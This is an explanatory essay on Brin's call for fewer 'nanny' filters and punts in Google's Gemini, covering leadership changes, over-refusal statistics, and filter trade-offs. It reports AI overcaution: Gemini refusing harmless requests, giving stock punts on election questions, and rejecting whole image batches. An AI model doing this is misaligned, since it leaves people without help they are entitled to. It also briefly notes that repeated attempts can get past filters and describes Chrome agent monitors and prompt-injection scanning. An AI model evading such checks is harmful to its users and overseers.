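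In June, Brin admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding, but praised the speed of its Gemini 3.5 Flash model. He had told the Gemini staff 15 months earlier that code mattered most. The division either didn't give coding the priority he wanted or did so too slowly.

Two of Cai's sources blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left fewer resources for coding. Four thought bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals at releasing models. The 2025 memo had asked for clear responsibility and shared technical leadership, so Brin seems to have seen part of the problem early but not fixed it. He may have been too confident about computing power. In December 2025 he told a Stanford audience that Google's chips and data centers gave it an advantage few could match, but the Gemini team was competing with Google's cloud business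 for those chips.

By August 2026, Google had delayed its next flagship model two months after internal tests showed it still trailing in areas such as coding. On 5 August the company announced that Kavukcuoglu would replace Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, left at the same time, and Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day. At a staff meeting the next day, executives said that several nontechnical teams would move from the division into Google's corporate structure.

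Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. He and Pichai both wrote that he would now concentrate on the larger questions around AGI, which Hassabis felt was "close at hand". Cai linked the reorganization to Google's effort to catch up, and one source said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. If so, Brin probably had some influence on the decision, but nothing connects it to his memo from 17 months earlier.

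Google was working on Gemini 4 when the leadership changed and had released it by December 2026. The model is among the strongest public ones, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

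## Nanny products, filters and trust in users

Brin's complaint about filters and punts could apply to several parts of Gemini. The filters that block requests or answers run separately from the model, and a punt is often a stock reply for a whole topic. The model itself can also refuse, because post-training has made it likely to decline certain requests. Usage rules limit what people may do with the product, and Google can enforce them by closing accounts, without changing any answers.

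Google uses most of these at once. Its February *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI describes policies on subjects such as dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. Google trains its models to follow the policies, then adds safety filters and "conditional system instructions", which are written instructions that apply only in some situations. Removing one layer may therefore make no difference to a user if another stops the same request.

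These measures also have different purposes. Some keep Gemini from offending people or taking sides in a dispute, while others keep it from helping someone hurt people, for example by making a weapon. Google also holds back some answers because the model might get them wrong, and the best way to fix that is to make the model more reliable.

Brin didn't say which of these he meant, and The Verge's word "guardrails" covers all of them. "Nanny" suggests limits that protect users from themselves or from being upset, more than limits that protect other people from users, but one word is weak evidence. Brin asked for "capable products" in the same passage, so he may have thought a better model would need fewer punts.

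### Gemini's troubles before the memo

Google had reason to worry about its own interventions. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and users who asked for medieval Vikings or the pope reported getting nonwhite figures. Google paused the feature. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a largely right-wing backlash and a $90 billion selloff in Alphabet's stock. Pichai told staff that the images had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable".

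Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that was plainly wrong. This tuning overrode what users had asked for and produced the famous pictures. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Those refusals are less well known, but they were closer to what Brin later complained about.

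Brin discussed the failure on 2 March 2024 at AGI House, a gathering place for AI developers in San Francisco. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, which he blamed mostly on a lack of thorough testing. He said that Google didn't fully understand why its text model leaned left in many cases, and that other companies' models would also produce strange, far-left statements if people tested them hard enough. He thought a week of fixes had made Gemini at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested.

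That diagnosis implied a need for more testing, which is compatible with Brin's call for fewer filters in the memo a year later. A company that knows exactly where its model fails can restrict only those cases.

Brin also said that day that some caution was justified. According to *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024), a machine transcript of the session, when asked about health care he said Google was "definitely not prepared" to invite people to ask its AI any medical question, because AI was making mistakes. He hoped that it might eventually study a patient's history and scans in depth, perhaps with a doctor in between. He was less sure that Google could draw a line on misinformation, because people disagree about what counts.

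Google also restricted Gemini's answers about elections during the 2024 election year. Gemini answered questions about candidates or parties with a stock reply that pointed people to Google Search, even when the questions had simple factual answers. This is probably the clearest example of what Brin meant by a punt.

In a December 2025 talk to Stanford students, Brin traced Google's caution to the years after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to the transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), he said Google had invested too little in computing power and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight".

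He was talking about whether to release a chatbot at all, which is a bigger decision than how many filters to put on one. But the episode helps explain Brin's impatience in the memo. Google had held back a product for fear of embarrassing mistakes, and then a competitor became famous because the public tolerated such mistakes, though people may be less forgiving of mistakes that injure someone.

### How far trust in users goes

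"Trust our users" is a good argument for answering when someone asks Gemini for the main arguments for and against a candidate. They can weigh the answer themselves, as they would a newspaper column, and declining to answer treats them as unable to. The argument doesn't help when someone asks what time the polls close, because a sensible voter who gets the wrong time can still miss the vote. That case depends on whether Gemini can find the right answer, and Google already uses its search tools to support answers that need fresh information.

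Questions about medicine doses are harder. A parent who asks how much painkiller to give a toddler almost certainly means well, but caution is still needed because the model may get the dose wrong without the parent noticing. Brin told the Stanford audience that AI makes enough mistakes that people are "always like supervising them anyway". When he asks for five ideas, he expects to throw out about three. That works for choosing a gift, but a parent who doesn't know the right dose can't judge the answer that way. Refusing to answer is also risky, since the parent may guess. Gemini would probably do better to quote the official dosing instructions and tell the parent to check them against the package.

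Trusting the user is enough to decide how to handle most requests for pictures of historical figures. Someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 should get a realistic one, whether it is for a school project or a novel. Google might still want to stop people from making propaganda, but changing the soldier's race does nothing to prevent that. Trusting the user helps less when the request is only for "a doctor", because the user hasn't said what the doctor should look like and the generator has to choose.

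Trust in users is not enough when the subject is weapons. Nearly everyone who asks how a nerve agent works is a student, a writer or just curious, so Google would almost always be right to trust them. But in the rare case where that trust was misplaced, most of the victims would be people who had never used Gemini and had not agreed to the risk.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results) for an August release, describes tests that support this concern. Experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons got modestly more help from the model than from the web, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios that Google tested. The model fell short of Google's critical threshold because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain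 details. It did reach the lower "alert threshold", and Google released it with updated safeguards.

A company can also trust some users more than others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, has a section on "trusted access", which usually means giving vetted people capabilities that the public doesn't get. This could help a biologist whose legitimate questions would otherwise look alarming, but it is much narrower than trusting every user.

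The case for letting users judge for themselves assumes they are adults, and some are children. A 12-year-old and a 40-year-old might ask the same question about dieting and need different answers. Google applies "heightened protocols and mitigations" to users under 18, but these work only if Google knows the user's age. A child using a parent's account may get the answer meant for an adult.

### What a filter costs

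An invented example shows why even an accurate filter can annoy many people. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It then blocks 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Whether that is worth it depends on what the 950 requests would have led to. If each wrongful block wastes two minutes, users lose 666 hours in total. Losing that much time would be absurd if the filter only prevented 950 rude jokes, but easy to justify if it prevented a single death.

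The harm from over-refusal also goes beyond wasted time. Filters tend to react to subjects and wording, so they are more likely to block someone asking about sexual health, an abusive partner or computer security than someone planning a vacation. Some of these people have nobody else to ask. Others will switch to a product with weaker safeguards, which leaves them less safe than a more permissive Gemini would. A further problem with punting on political questions is that Google ends up deciding which subjects are too contested for its users to discuss.

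Filters are also weaker against the people it is most important to stop. If each attempt to get past the invented filter independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Google can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but a filter is still better at stopping casual misuse than at stopping a determined attacker. The argument for filters is that casual misuse can also be dangerous once a model can supply much of the skill an amateur lacks.

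A narrower filter avoids much of this conflict. Suppose it checks only the 1% of requests that touch on dangerous subjects, or 10,000 requests, and that these include all the harmful ones. Of these, 9,000 are harmless. Innocent questions about dangerous subjects look more suspicious, so suppose the filter wrongly blocks 10% of them instead of 2%. It then wrongly blocks 900 requests instead of 19,980, and still stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Google could in principle remove most of what irritated Brin and keep its protection against weapons.

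*Breaking changes migrating from 2.0-flash-lite to 2.5-flash-lite*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, shows how over-blocking can affect a customer. The developer was using Gemini to classify images in batches of 30. If one image was even close to pornographic, the newer model's service rejected the whole batch, gave "OTHER" as the reason and didn't identify the image. At the invented filter's 2% error rate, a batch of 30 harmless images would have a 45% chance of rejection. The developer was disappointed that newer models seemed to have more restrictive filters than older ones. This is only one customer's account, but it was posted long after Brin asked for fewer filters.

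### Gemini's restrictions after the memo

The first safety scores to attract attention after the memo showed a decline. TechCrunch's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety* reported in spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.1% worse than 2.0 Flash on text safety and 9.6% worse on image safety. These automated tests measure how often a model's answers break Google's policies when the prompt is text or an image. Google confirmed the decline. Its technical report acknowledged a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and avoiding policy violations, since a model that follows instructions more closely will also follow more of the ones it should refuse.

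Much of the model's development had probably happened before the memo, since the model came out within about two months of it. All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns* also placed the result in an industry-wide move toward more permissive models, with Meta and OpenAI as other examples. Google could easily have gone the same way without the memo.

Critics separately complained that spring about how little Google disclosed. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, in apparent violation of commitments it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google called the accusation "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow. When Google published a six-page card, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its safety information "meager",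 according to Fortune. The complaint is relevant to filters because outsiders need a company's published test results to judge whether it has loosened its restrictions sensibly.

Later model cards cover both sides of the trade-off by reporting "unjustified refusals" as well as policy violations. They measure these refusals with borderline prompts that a model should be able to answer safely. The table shows each model's change from its predecessor in percentage points, and a minus sign is an improvement in both columns. The figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 3.7 Flash card and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

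| Model | Date | Compared with | Policy violations (text) | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +1.1 |

In the first row, Gemini 3 Flash refused far fewer borderline prompts than 2.5 Flash and also broke Google's policies less often in text. So, at least on its own tests, Google reduced needless refusals without accepting more harmful answers. This is good evidence for the milder interpretation of the memo, that a more capable model needs less nannying.

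Since then the changes have been small, and the refusal figures in the table have risen slightly. Other releases also changed little, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* listing a 1.35-point fall in text violations and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* a 0.1-point rise. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called 3.1 Pro's everyday safety numbers "a wash" compared with its predecessor's. In the largest recent change, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 points worse than 3.7 Flash on the multilingual safety test, although Google's reviewers found that the failures across its tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

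The cards give changes but not the underlying rates, so a fall of 10.4 points could mean going from 12% to under 2% or from 50% to about 40%. Google DeepMind has also revised its tests and warns that recent results aren't comparable with those on earlier cards, so the rows can't be added up. Google ran the tests during development, so they probably measure the model without the full set of filters used in a finished product. A model can become less likely to refuse while a filter outside it becomes stricter, which may be what happened to the developer with the batches of images.

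Google's official position a year after the memo was to keep adding safeguards. The *Progress Report* describes "deepened" safeguards in Google's products and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which a specialist team tried to provoke harmful content. It comes closest to Brin's complaint in the foreword, where Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, writes that responsibility is also about "enabling broad access to these tools". Neither the report nor the 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards mention the memo. After 2024, Google had plenty of reason to reduce both bad answers and needless refusals even without the memo.

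Some of the newer safeguards restrict the AI more than the user. When Gemini acts for a user in Google's Chrome browser, it must ask them to confirm before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses a password. A second model reviews the actions Gemini proposes and blocks any that don't match what the user wanted. Another check scans web pages for hidden instructions that could hijack the agent. Users may find the confirmations tiresome, but it is hard to call them nannying when they leave the decision with the user.
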